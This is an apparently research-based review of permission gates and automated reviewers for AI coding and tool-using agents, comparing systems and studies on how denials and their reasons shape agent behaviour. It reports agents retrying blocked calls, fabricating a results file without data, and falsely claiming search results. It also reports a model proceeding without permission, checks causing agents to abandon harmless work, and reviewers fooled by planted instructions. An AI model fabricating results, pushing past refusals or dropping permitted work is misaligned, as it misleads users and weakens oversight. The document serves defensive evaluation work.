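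A reviewer that reads only the text of a command also doesn't see the code that the command runs, and the effect depends on that code. A person who sees a prompt for "python3 setup.py" has the same problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same standard clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the whole source code in another.

The Caper system first runs the agent's command in a sealed-off environment and records which files the command changes and what it tries to send. A model then judges those effects. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the earlier state, tells the agent why, and instructs it to choose a safer alternative.

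In tests where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block the harmful and harmless versions alike. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but it ran with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the test didn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

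Caper's decisions are more predictable in one respect, because it bases them on what the command did instead of on a guess. But it can only undo local changes. It can't roll back a delivered email, for example, so its sealed-off environment has no network access.

That limit matters more as automated review spreads beyond programming. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published figures cover only Claude Code, where most mistakes affect files that the user may be able to restore. They are weak evidence of how well the reviewer handles messages to other people.

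Some experienced users set auto mode not to approve messages. In Vorwerck's account, the platform engineering manager at Garner Health did this for email and Slack because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with other people on his behalf. An ask rule does this more reliably, because Claude Code applies it before the call reaches the reviewer.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI gives its reviewer fewer decisions to make. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve requests to act outside those limits, while the limits themselves stay the same.

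*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four of those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI estimates that, in general, auto-review leads to about 200 times fewer stops.

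| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder, actions the user has allowed | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Harmless or user-approved actions denied | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Agent receives | Usually the name of a rule | A rationale |
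| After repeated denials | Asks the person, if there is one | Stops the run |

The error rates don't show which reviewer is better, because each company chose its own test. OpenAI measured denials on requests that users had approved. Since people often approve things they shouldn't, some of those denials may have been correct. OpenAI's cases of overreach were artificial, so they may have been easier or harder to spot than Anthropic's real ones.

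Codex's reviewer gives a rationale with each denial, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent then finds an acceptable solution more than half the time. They didn't compare this with denials that lacked a rationale.

According to OpenAI, a user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may deny it again. Limiting the approval to one retry keeps a hasty approval from becoming a standing rule.

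The sandbox matters more than the reviewer for predictability, because an action that stays inside it is treated the same way every time, regardless of any model's judgment. In OpenAI's example, only about 7% of actions depended on the reviewer's judgment. The drawback is that the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't prevent harm there, such as the deletion of a file that the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

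An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products against planted instructions in a study that Anthropic paid for. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference reflects the models more than the reviewers, because attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no reviewer. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so OpenAI's reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

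OpenAI doesn't claim that its reviewer is as dependable as a fixed rule. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees".

### Predicting what the user would say

Auto mode and Auto-review mainly judge an action against a general policy and the current request. A reviewer could instead learn what a particular user tends to allow. This would suit decisions that depend on personal preference, such as whether a travel agent may see the user's calendar.

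Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked about 200 people whether an imaginary assistant could share certain data with certain tools, such as a passport number with a booking service. The predictor gives a language model the user's earlier answers and some background, such as age and attitude to privacy, and adds likely answers inferred from people with similar histories.

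The predictor matched users' decisions 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests.

If a user hands 100 requests to the automated reviewer, they can expect about 15 wrong decisions. They could instead hand over 26, expect one or two wrong decisions, and answer the other 74 themselves. This is much safer but removes only a quarter of the prompts.

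The test was also easier than real use because it included only "always share" and "never share" answers. More than half of all answers were a "yes" or "no" that applied only once, which suggests that people often don't have a fixed preference for a system to learn.

The predictor needs some history to be useful. For a new user it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than the 69% it would have scored by always predicting "share". Including the user's answers to one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. But history helps only if the user is consistent. For one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, accuracy was 49%.

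A predictor also learns people's mistakes. Participants agreed to share data the task didn't need 78.2% of the time when the assistant presented the data as necessary and they believed it. A system trained on those answers will keep sharing too much, and will be counted as accurate because its decisions match the participants' answers.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) replaced the history with a short statement of the user's attitude to privacy. They asked 307 smartphone users to describe this attitude, which took a median of about eight minutes, and collected 14,682 of their decisions about app permissions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, agreed with 66.5% of the decisions without the statement and 70.4% with it.

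The average gain was small, but changes for individual users ranged from a rise in agreement of 54.6 percentage points to a fall of 33.3. Users can't easily tell beforehand whether personalisation will raise or lower agreement for them, so a personalised reviewer may be less predictable for its owner than a general one.

When participants saw a decision that contradicted their own, along with the model's justification, they accepted the model's decision 48.6% of the time. They accepted it more often when the model had been stricter than they were (about 60%) than when it had been more permissive (27%). Some had probably missed a relevant fact when they made their own decision, but others may have found the justification persuasive, as phone users did with the reassuring sentences in Elbitar's experiments.

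Following a user's wishes can make decisions less safe. The study included requests that an app had no good reason to make, such as access unrelated to its purpose, and participants refused only 55% of them. When the privacy statement was added, a second model, Mistral Medium 3, granted 8.8% of these requests against the user's refusal, up from 4.4%. Groschupp and colleagues suggest returning uncertain decisions to the user, which brings back some of the prompts that the system was meant to remove.

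## What an agent does after a refusal, with and without a reason

An agent that is told why a tool call was denied can rule out every other call with the same fault, not just the one it tried, so it should waste fewer attempts. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents given reasons do waste fewer attempts, but the evidence that they also finish more jobs is weaker.

### Eight ways to clean up branches

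Suppose the agent asked to "clean up old branches" can think of eight methods, and the user would accept only two.

| Method | Would the user accept it? |
|---|---|
| Delete the three old server branches together | No, it changes the shared server |
| Delete them one at a time | No, it changes the shared server |
| Delete only the server branches already in main | No, it changes the shared server |
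| Delete only the server branches the user created | No, it changes the shared server |
| Rename the server branches to mark them as old | No, it changes the shared server |
| Delete every old local branch, merged or not | No, it could destroy unfinished work |
| Delete merged local branches | Yes |
| List the old branches and ask which should go | Yes |

The agent tries the first method, and the permission gate denies it. After a bare denial, seven methods remain, two of them acceptable. If the agent picks among them at random without repeating itself, each of the five bad methods is equally likely to come before, between or after the two good ones. On average, a third of the bad methods come first, which means 1.67 more denials and then a success. In general, with n methods left and k of them acceptable:

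```
average further tries  =  (n + 1) / (k + 1)

after a bare denial    =  (7 + 1) / (2 + 1)  =  2.67
after a reason         =  (3 + 1) / (2 + 1)  =  1.33
```

If the denial explains that the branches are on a shared server, the agent can also rule out the other four server methods. That leaves three methods, and the average falls to 1.33 tries. The reason saves 1.33 denials on average, so it is worth giving if it takes less effort than 1.33 more denials would.

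Extra prompts mostly take up a person's time. In Yan's simulated day, people who approved every action took about 8 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 1.33 extra prompts take about 11 seconds, so giving a reason saves time if the user can type it faster than that. Reasons attached to a permission rule take even less time per refusal, because whoever writes the rule writes each reason once and the harness reuses it.

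The average includes some long runs of denials. When the first denial gives no reason, the agent has a 48% chance of being denied at least twice more in a row. Claude Code's auto mode returns the decision to the user after three consecutive denials, so nearly half of these jobs would interrupt the user. When the first denial includes the reason, the agent can be denied at most once more.

A reason saves the agent more attempts when more of its other methods share the same fault. If the agent had first tried to delete every old local branch, the reason for that denial would have ruled out nothing else on the list and saved no attempts. A capable model may also guess that the shared server was the problem, and then it learns little from the reason.

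Agents sometimes repeat a call that has just failed. An agent that forgot its earlier denials and chose from all eight methods again would need four more tries on average, or 1.5 if it remembered only the reason. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment with very small models in which a record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A description of the failure removed about three quarters of that increase.

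### A reason, a bare "no" and silence

*MetaPermit* tests how much its system's reasons help. The test uses 70 cases that had led to denials, two for each combination of seven task sets and five styles of attack. In each case, an attacker had planted an instruction in material that the agent would read. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, ran all the cases under three conditions. After a denial, it received a structured reason, the generic message "Tool call denied", or no message.

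When the agent tries to pay the wrong account, for example, the structured reason states that the details don't match the user's request and, where possible, names the unexpected recipient. It also includes an instruction to make only the calls that the original request needs. Because the agent receives the explanation and the instruction together, the test can't show which of them helps.

| After a denial, the agent received | Tasks completed, all 70 runs | Recovery | Denied again | Later tool calls |
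|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 4.9 |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 4.3 |
| No message | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 5.3 |

Recovery here means that the agent completed the user's task despite at least one denial during the run. When the denial included a reason, the agent did best on every measure except the number of later tool calls. Making more calls isn't necessarily bad, because an agent that keeps working makes more of them than one that gives up.

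The groups are small, though. The recovery percentages imply that about 16 of 32 runs recovered with the reason, 13 of 40 with the generic message and 15 of 43 with silence. A rough 95% interval for the effect of giving the reason instead of the generic message runs from 5 points worse to 40 points better. The three conditions are identical until the first denial, so the gap between 32 and 43 runs with a denial is presumably chance, and it is a large one for a test of 70 cases.

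The figures for completed tasks are weaker evidence than they look. Agents completed 42 tasks with the reason and 35 with silence, but the implied counts show that only one of the seven extra completions came from a run with a denial. In the other six runs, the gate denied nothing, so the agent never saw a reason. Agents also completed five more tasks with the reason than with the generic message, and three of those five came from runs with a denial.

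The test can't show much about safety either. The benchmark counted no successful attacks when the agent got the reason or the generic message, and two when it got no message. The paper doesn't explain those two, but in its main tests with the same model, all six apparent successes were false alarms because the attacker's target appeared only in the model's private reasoning.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of whether agents use the content of a reason. In the system it studies, a second model predicts the consequences of each action. If the predicted consequences are bad enough, the system blocks the action and returns the prediction to the agent as an explanation, and the agent proposes a different action. The researchers replaced these explanations with irrelevant text and let the agent revise its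 action.

Zhao and colleagues give this figure in detail for only one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Its score for completing tasks fell by 10.5 points, from 82.4 to about 71.9 out of 100, while its score for staying within safety limits rose by 3.5 points. The agent evidently needed the content of the explanation to complete tasks, but not to stay within the limits. It may have scored better on safety because it did less, though the researchers didn't test that.

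Results on detailed reasons are mixed. In one study cited by Woo and colleagues, messages that named permitted alternatives raised successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another, on agents that write database queries, the database's raw error message worked about as well as a fuller explanation. A raw error message already contains some information about what went wrong, so it is closer to a short reason than to a bare denial.

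### LEANGUARD's larger test

The customer-service experiment in *LEANGUARD* is much larger, with 278 tasks for each of five Qwen models. With feedback, the agent received the names of the failed rules, the evidence behind them, and a hint in plain language, for example to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

| | Bare denial | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
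| Denied actions recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The number of blocked calls fell by 27%. Agents attempted each denied action about 1.4 times instead of 1.6, and they tried fewer different forbidden actions. The second change accounts for slightly more than half of the fall. It is consistent with agents applying a reason to a whole class of calls, since remembering not to repeat one call wouldn't keep them from trying others.

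The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, hardly benefited from the feedback. Its blocked calls fell by 10%, compared with 40% for the other four models together, and it recovered five actions both with it and without it. A reason helps only if the model acts on it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that some models follow an explained refusal from a search tool, while others, including more capable ones, largely ignore it.

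Recoveries rose from 34 to 48, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Agents also completed 28 more tasks out of 1,390, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Tasks that included a recovery account for only 10 of the 28. Some of the other 18 may come from agents that took a different permitted route, which doesn't count as a recovery in this study.

With feedback, completion rose by 2 to 6 percentage points for four of the models and fell for the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, from 75.9% to 71.2%. The developers don't think feedback caused the fall. The large model completed 43 tasks only in the version that gave denials without a reason, and in 35 of those, the agent with feedback never received a denial. Each task ran once, the agent's choices were partly random, and the simulated customer could respond differently each time, so two runs could diverge before the gate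 blocked anything.

This explanation is convincing, but it also applies to the gains. The smallest model's completion rate was 3.9 points higher with feedback, although its recoveries didn't change. The largest model's rate was 4.7 points lower, although its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. In this experiment, any one model's completion rate seems to depend more on luck than on feedback. The results for blocked calls and recoveries are better evidence because they measure what happens after a denial.

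Even with feedback, agents recovered fewer than one in ten denied actions. The developers sorted all 1,613 policy denials from both versions by what the agent would have needed to do next.

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the details of the call | 252 |
| Stop, because the action was already done | 191 |
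| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Stop, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |

In the first group, the telecom agent made nearly all the calls to try to operate tools on the customer's own phone. The agent can't tell from a denial without a reason which of the six applies, and asking the customer to confirm won't help if the job is already done.

In about a fifth of these denials, the right response was to stop, which the recovery rate counts as a failure.

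### Computing a permitted call

Even with feedback, the agent has to work out a new call itself. LEANGUARD's developers also built a program that searches for a call the rules would allow. Because the rules are code, the program can change some details of the denied call and test the result against them.

The program needs a list of possible edits and a definition of which edits preserve what the user wanted. It then looks for an edited call x′ that meets two conditions:

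```
x′ preserves the intent of the original call x
and
the policy allows x′ in the current situation
```

Suppose an account has already spent 60 of its budget of 100, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The most it can spend is 40, so the program can propose that amount if the task allows a smaller purchase. The program tries up to 32 edits in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove makes the call allowed under the policy.

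The developers ran the program on the recorded denials after the experiment ended. It could only help with the 252 calls that had the wrong details, since editing a call can't supply a missing approval or earlier step. It found a permitted version of 88 of them (35%, or 5% of all denials), usually in about two milliseconds. Most fixes were simple: 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

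In the branch example, a computed call would take the agent straight to an acceptable method. But the agents in the experiment never received the computed calls, so nobody knows how much they would have helped. Agents that found the same fix by themselves completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. But agents that can find the fix may also be better at the rest of the job, or have easier tasks.

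This method was also least useful for the best model. Only 6 of that model's denials came from wrong details, and the program fixed none of them.

A permitted call may still not be what the customer wants. A customer who wanted the refund on a gift card may not want it on the original credit card. The proof covers only the policy and the programmed definition of intent, so LEANGUARD's design sends the edited call through the permission gate again. If the action needs confirmation, the customer has to confirm the new version, even if they approved the old one.

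### When the agent should stop

If all eight methods in the branch example changed the shared server, an agent refused without a reason might try the other seven before giving up, while an agent that knew the reason could stop at once and tell the user.

Woo and colleagues tested a similar case with a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a results file and check it with tests, but the service refused access. In half of the runs, the agent saw only the ordinary error. In the other half, it also received a note saying that retrying or changing the call wouldn't help and that it should tell the user what had happened.

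In all 12 runs with the note, the agent made one request and reported the problem. Without the note, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs. It averaged 7.7 requests with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger one. In 5 of those 12 runs, it wrote a results file despite having no data, so the contents were made up.

An invented result is much worse than a few wasted calls, because the user may rely on it. However, the test used only six tasks per model. The note also contained a directive and appeared in a different part of the conversation from the original error, so the test shows that a fuller refusal can prevent this failure, but not that the reason alone did so.

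Agents can also stop too soon. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of learned safety checks for coding agents, found that the checks made the agent safer in 129 runs, and in 100 of those the agent still did all the harmless work. But across the whole study, the checks led the agent to leave some harmless work undone in 55 runs. Its developers consider this abandoned work the main remaining problem.

Some systems end the run when they detect an attack. In *ToolSafe* (2026), that approach clearly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, whereas returning feedback and letting the agent continue improved both safety and completion. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of being allowed to continue. The experiments with bare denials suggest that much of the benefit comes from the chance to continue, since LEANGUARD's agents completed most of their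 tasks without being given reasons.

A reason should make clear how far the refusal extends. An agent told "You can't delete branches on the shared server" can still clean up the local branches, whereas "You can't clean up branches" would end the whole job, including the part the user wanted.

### Could a reason help the agent break the rule?

An agent that is given a reason for a refusal learns what blocked it. If the agent is still trying to achieve the forbidden result, perhaps because of a planted instruction or because it puts finishing the task ahead of getting permission, a detailed reason may help it choose its next attempt. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would carry on without asking the user's permission, which gives this worry some basis.

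The usual defence of explaining a refusal is that the rule still applies whatever the agent knows about it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent that receives feedback can give up the action or revise it, and the same guard checks the revised version. If a gate detects every deletion on a server, an agent that knows why one was denied still can't delete anything there.

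MetaPermit's test with 95 malicious calls supports this reply, since the system approved none of them even though the planted text revealed the rule. But the developers wrote those calls in advance, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an agent could read each denial and adapt its next call.

The results from LEANGUARD are also reassuring. Another model reviewed the conversations for breaches of the company's written policy, including parts that the formal rules don't cover. It flagged 6.5% of them with feedback and 5.6% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The agents were fairly small models doing customer-service work, and a more capable or determined agent might make more use of the feedback.

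The reply is weakest when the gate misses some ways to reach a result, as a text-matching rule would miss the script cleanup.sh. The same problem arises if the agent can supply the missing condition itself. A reason such as "the customer has not confirmed" is safe to give only if the harness gets the confirmation from the customer rather than from the agent. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once. In the experiment, though, a model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly.

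When the gate can make mistakes, an agent that isn't told why it was refused can get a forbidden action through by accident. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 17% of both server deletions and renames of server branches, the same share of real overreach that Anthropic's reviewer missed in March. In the branch example, an agent searching at random after a bare denial would make an average of 1.33 more attempts to change the server. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, one would succeed about 20% of the time, even though the agent had no intent to evade the rule. An agent that understood and followed the reason would make no such attempts.

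Whether giving a reason for a refusal makes the user safer depends mainly on what the agent does with it. A reason stops an agent that has misunderstood a request from attempting blocked actions by accident, but it may also help an agent that is following an attacker's instructions make more effective deliberate attempts. The harness often can't distinguish between the two.

Designers can limit the risk without going back to bare denials. In *StepGuard* (2026), the agent receives a message asking it to reconsider, but not the guard's reasoning. This hides the details of the check, but also hides information the agent could have used to find a permitted action. A compromise is to tell the agent what the user wants to protect and what it may do instead, without describing how the harness detects violations. The explained denial in the branch example does this by mentioning the shared server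 and suggesting local branches.

A limit on retries helps with agents that don't cooperate. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that gives corrective feedback up to a set number of times. If the agent still hasn't fixed the problem, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

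## How the wording and placement of a refusal change the result

An agent can respond differently to two refusals that give the same reason, depending on their wording and where they appear in the conversation. Four relevant studies from September to November 2026 mostly cover missing data, server errors and badly formed calls, and only rarely forbidden actions. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models interpret refusals than of whether they comply with them.

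### Five replies from a search tool

A search tool normally returns its closest matches even if none of them contains the answer, and an agent may treat those matches as evidence. *Search Engines Never Say No* reports what happened when the tool refused instead. The researchers took 557 questions and hid every Wikipedia passage that could answer them, so the right response was "unknown". The agents' instructions always allowed that response, and the researchers measured how often each agent gave it.

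Whenever an agent searched for one of these answers, the tool returned one of five replies:

- **Bare token:** only the text "NULL_RESULT".
- **Empty list:** a list of results with nothing in it.
- **Explanation:** the token, plus a statement that the search found nothing reliable and the index may not contain the information.
- **Directive:** the explanation, plus advice to consider a different query or answer "unknown".
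- **Soft warning:** the usual irrelevant passages, below a warning that they may be irrelevant.

The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, answered with "unknown". The questions came from two public collections, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA.

| Reply from the tool | Qwen3-8B, NQ | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5, NQ | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
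|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 15.2 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 40.7 |
| Soft warning | 20.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| Bare token | 83.3 | 96.0 | 25.3 | 74.0 |
| Empty list | 85.6 | 96.7 | 25.3 | 71.7 |
| Explanation | 90.7 | 97.3 | 34.2 | 80.3 |
| Directive | 94.9 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 91.7 |

The directive worked best in all four columns, followed by the explanation. The bare token and the empty list were about equal. The soft warning helped little, adding at most 5.4 percentage points, probably because it left the irrelevant passages there to read.

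Qwen3-8B's results depended mainly on whether the tool refused at all, while Haiku's depended much more on the wording. On NQ, Haiku answered "unknown" to a quarter of the questions after a bare token and to more than two thirds after a directive. The directive also cut its wrong answers from 50.6% with the usual passages to 16.7%. But Haiku also gave fewer correct answers from memory, 9.3% instead of 14.8%.

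### Models that answer anyway

Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, largely ignored the tool's refusals. They responded more to a sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) requiring the answer "unknown" if the search results didn't support an answer. In that condition, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual.

| "Unknown" answers, NQ / HotpotQA | Passages as usual | Tool's explanation | Tool's directive | System prompt |
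|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% / 2.3% | 1.6% / 4.0% | 6.2% / 4.7% | 11.3% / 16.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.4% / 2.0% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 5.4% / 7.3% | 21.4% / 20.0% |

Haiku showed the opposite pattern. The sentence in the system prompt raised its figures only to 24.9% and 47.3%, far below the results with the tool's directive. The best place for an instruction can therefore differ between models from the same company. However, the comparison doesn't isolate placement, because the two instructions were worded differently and a model following the system prompt had to notice for itself that the passages were irrelevant. The researchers also didn't report giving Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 both the refusal and the system prompt sentence, which would be the obvious thing to try.

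After the tool's explanation, Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory. On average, they answered about 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or noncommittal answers to about 43%, although the automatic scoring counted some correct answers as wrong.

Search-R1, a model trained to search, often claimed to have found something after a search was refused. Its training had rewarded correct answers but never "unknown". After four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius is the father of Laertes, which is true, although its searches had returned nothing.

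These results all concern missing information. An agent that answers from memory after a failed search breaks no rule, and its answer may well be right. An agent that has been refused permission to delete a branch could delete it only by getting around the refusal. So the scores don't show that Sonnet and Opus, which scored low, would push past a permission denial, or that Qwen, which scored high, would respect one. They do show that models differ in how much weight they give to text in a tool result, which matters for permissions because the harness normally puts a refusal there.

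### Moving the same sentence

Woo and colleagues tested placement more directly by keeping the guidance the same and changing where it appeared. They made tool calls fail in three ways. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, change the value identified in the error after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a final one, such as a permission denial. Each kind of error had its own sentence of guidance. They also turned off the models' randomness, so any difference in the next action came from how they presented the failure.

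In the first study, the guidance appeared either at the end of the tool result or in a note at the end of the user's original message. The note also described the failed call, which the researchers removed from the conversation. The table shows how often five of the eight models correctly repeated the call after a temporary error.

| Model | Error alone | Guidance in the tool result | Guidance in the user's message |
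|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B almost never followed the advice to retry when it was in the tool result, but always followed it when it was in the user's message. Qwen3.5-9B followed it nearly every time in either place.

Moving an error without adding guidance could make models less likely to stop. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B both stopped after every final error when the error was in the tool result. When the researchers moved the error into the user's message without adding a directive, Qwen2.5-7B stopped only 30% of the time and Qwen3-8B 60%. Both stopped every time again once the message included an instruction to stop and tell the user.

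Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, kept calling the tool after final errors, and no wording the researchers tried stopped it. Even "Do not call any tool again." failed in all 60 scenarios. Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding a new user message after it made the model stop in 59 of 60.

### Should the refused call stay in the conversation?

The second study placed the same note either in a new user message after the failed call or in the user's original message, with the failed call removed. The choice made little difference except for the two larger Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of final errors when it received only the error and 100% when the note followed the failed call, but only 2% when the note replaced the call.

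Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into recordings of real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action 57.8% of the time when the failed call stayed and 45.6% when it was removed. With another model, the difference was smaller and could easily be chance. The recordings came from only six sessions, so neither result is strong evidence. Both models did about 34 points better with the failed call and the note than with the error alone, a much larger effect than removing the call had.

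These results favour leaving the refused call in place, returning the refusal as its result, and putting the directive in a new message after that result. This order also works for a harness that must return a result for every call. The researchers used it to deliver the note that kept their coding agent from inventing data.

The new message carries a risk because it copies the tool's error text into a user message, and models tend to give user messages more authority than tool results. If an attacker controls that text, the harness would present the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user. Woo and colleagues didn't test this. A permission gate can avoid the problem by including none of the tool's text in its message.

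The study used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and mostly invented scenarios. It doesn't show whether the largest commercial models respond to placement the same way.

### Guidance that made an agent give up

In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested a message meant to help agents recover from faults. The agents had to read some files, create an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems) and write a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The test introduced faults during the job, such as server errors and a short limit on requests. If an agent tried to finish with steps still undone, the test harness could give it another turn and one of two messages.

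The neutral message invited the agent to "take one more ordinary turn" and said it could keep or change its answer. The guided message listed the unfinished steps, named the tool for checking the result, warned against getting around a permission denial, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did worse with guidance. It fully completed 124 of 216 runs with guidance and 142 with the neutral message. When Gupta paired runs of the same task under the same conditions, guidance did better in two pairs and worse in 20. Results for two other OpenAI models were inconclusive.

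All 20 losses involved a request limit that lasted one or five seconds. In each one, the agent received the guidance and called none of the six tools it still had available. It reported that the task was incomplete and blamed the limit. In 15 of the matching runs, the agent received the neutral message and went back to work.

The agents did exactly what the last sentence of the guidance said, so that sentence is an obvious possible cause. But Gupta points out that the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences between the guided and neutral messages. The guided message also left out the names of the tools for the unfinished steps and the number of seconds to wait, and either omission could have left the agent unsure how to continue. A small follow-up on parts of the message couldn't identify a single cause either.

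The main experiment also had no group without a message, so it compares guidance only with a neutral reminder. In an earlier experiment on similar tasks, GPT-4o mini fully completed 44 of 144 runs with no message, 93 with the neutral reminder and 89 with guidance. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the benefit comes from letting the agent continue, although some of the extra successes happened in runs that never received a message.

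Guidance also made the outcome less predictable. Gupta ran each task twice. On tasks with a request limit, the two runs ended differently in 14 of 36 pairs with guidance and in 2 of 36 with the neutral message.

The main result, 20 losses to two, is less certain than it looks because it comes from only nine tasks, built from three basic situations. A test that treats the nine tasks as independent gives p = 0.016, while one that groups them by situation gives p = 0.25.

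In the fault most like a permission denial, the agent lost permission to write partway through the job. It couldn't complete the task with either message, so this fault couldn't show whether the wording mattered. "Report incomplete" was good advice in that case but bad advice with a five-second limit, because waiting would have solved the problem.

Guidance can also help. A later version showed the agent which actions had run and advised it on the next step. On six new tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in at least 161 of 192 runs, up from 142 with neutral feedback. This test doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the added information. In related tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly all the recoverable cases with or without the advice.

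### A refusal that listed what was missing

Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions about a database and recommends improvements (*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, 2026). They ran it with 39 open models and one commercial model, and collected 14,008 refused calls. Most refusals were for calls in the wrong format or reports that cited evidence the server couldn't verify.

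For ten days the researchers could see only the reason for each refusal, because the server didn't log the contents of the call. When they began saving the contents for two models, they found nine refusals with the same message, which listed three missing fields. Four came from one model, which each time had put its database command in the field for the type of change, named the rationale field "reason", and supplied one piece of evidence where the server expected a list. The other model received the same message for several different mistakes.

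Bozoğlan and colleagues conclude that naming the missing fields wasn't enough. They argue that a model tends to copy what is already in the conversation, so the sentence beside the failed call can't fully offset the effect of the call. They cite Gumaan's experiment with very small models, in which a record of the failed call made a repeat much more likely.

Their data are weak evidence for that argument. The message was accurate about the format but unhelpful, since the model had supplied all three pieces of information. "Rename 'reason' to 'rationale'" would have been easier to act on than a statement that the rationale was missing. The four similar calls cited different evidence and may have come from separate runs, in which case some were first attempts rather than repeats. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the failed call is removed from the conversation.

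Woo and colleagues tested this with larger models than Gumaan's. With the same note in a new message, removing the failed call lowered correct responses by 3.8 points in one group of models and 1.9 in the other. Both drops were small enough to meet their standard for no meaningful difference. Their note still described the call, so the model could have copied it from there. But they also found that the failed exchange made models less likely on average to repeat the call, and more likely in only about 12% of cases. Copying may be mainly a problem for very small models.

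The database study also found a directive that was wrong. An answer needed a field called "presentation", which one tool required. If the model put the field in a call to a related tool, the server returned an instruction to remove it, then failed the run because the field was missing. The saved calls don't show whether a model ever deleted the field because of that instruction, but following it couldn't have solved the problem.

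The researchers then changed the server to accept misnamed fields when the meaning was unambiguous. If a field belonged to another tool, the refusal now included that tool's name. After five such changes, six models each passed between 6 and 21 more of about 30 test runs. Some of that gain may not be real, because the researchers chose models that had scored badly and some of the earlier scores combined runs from different days.

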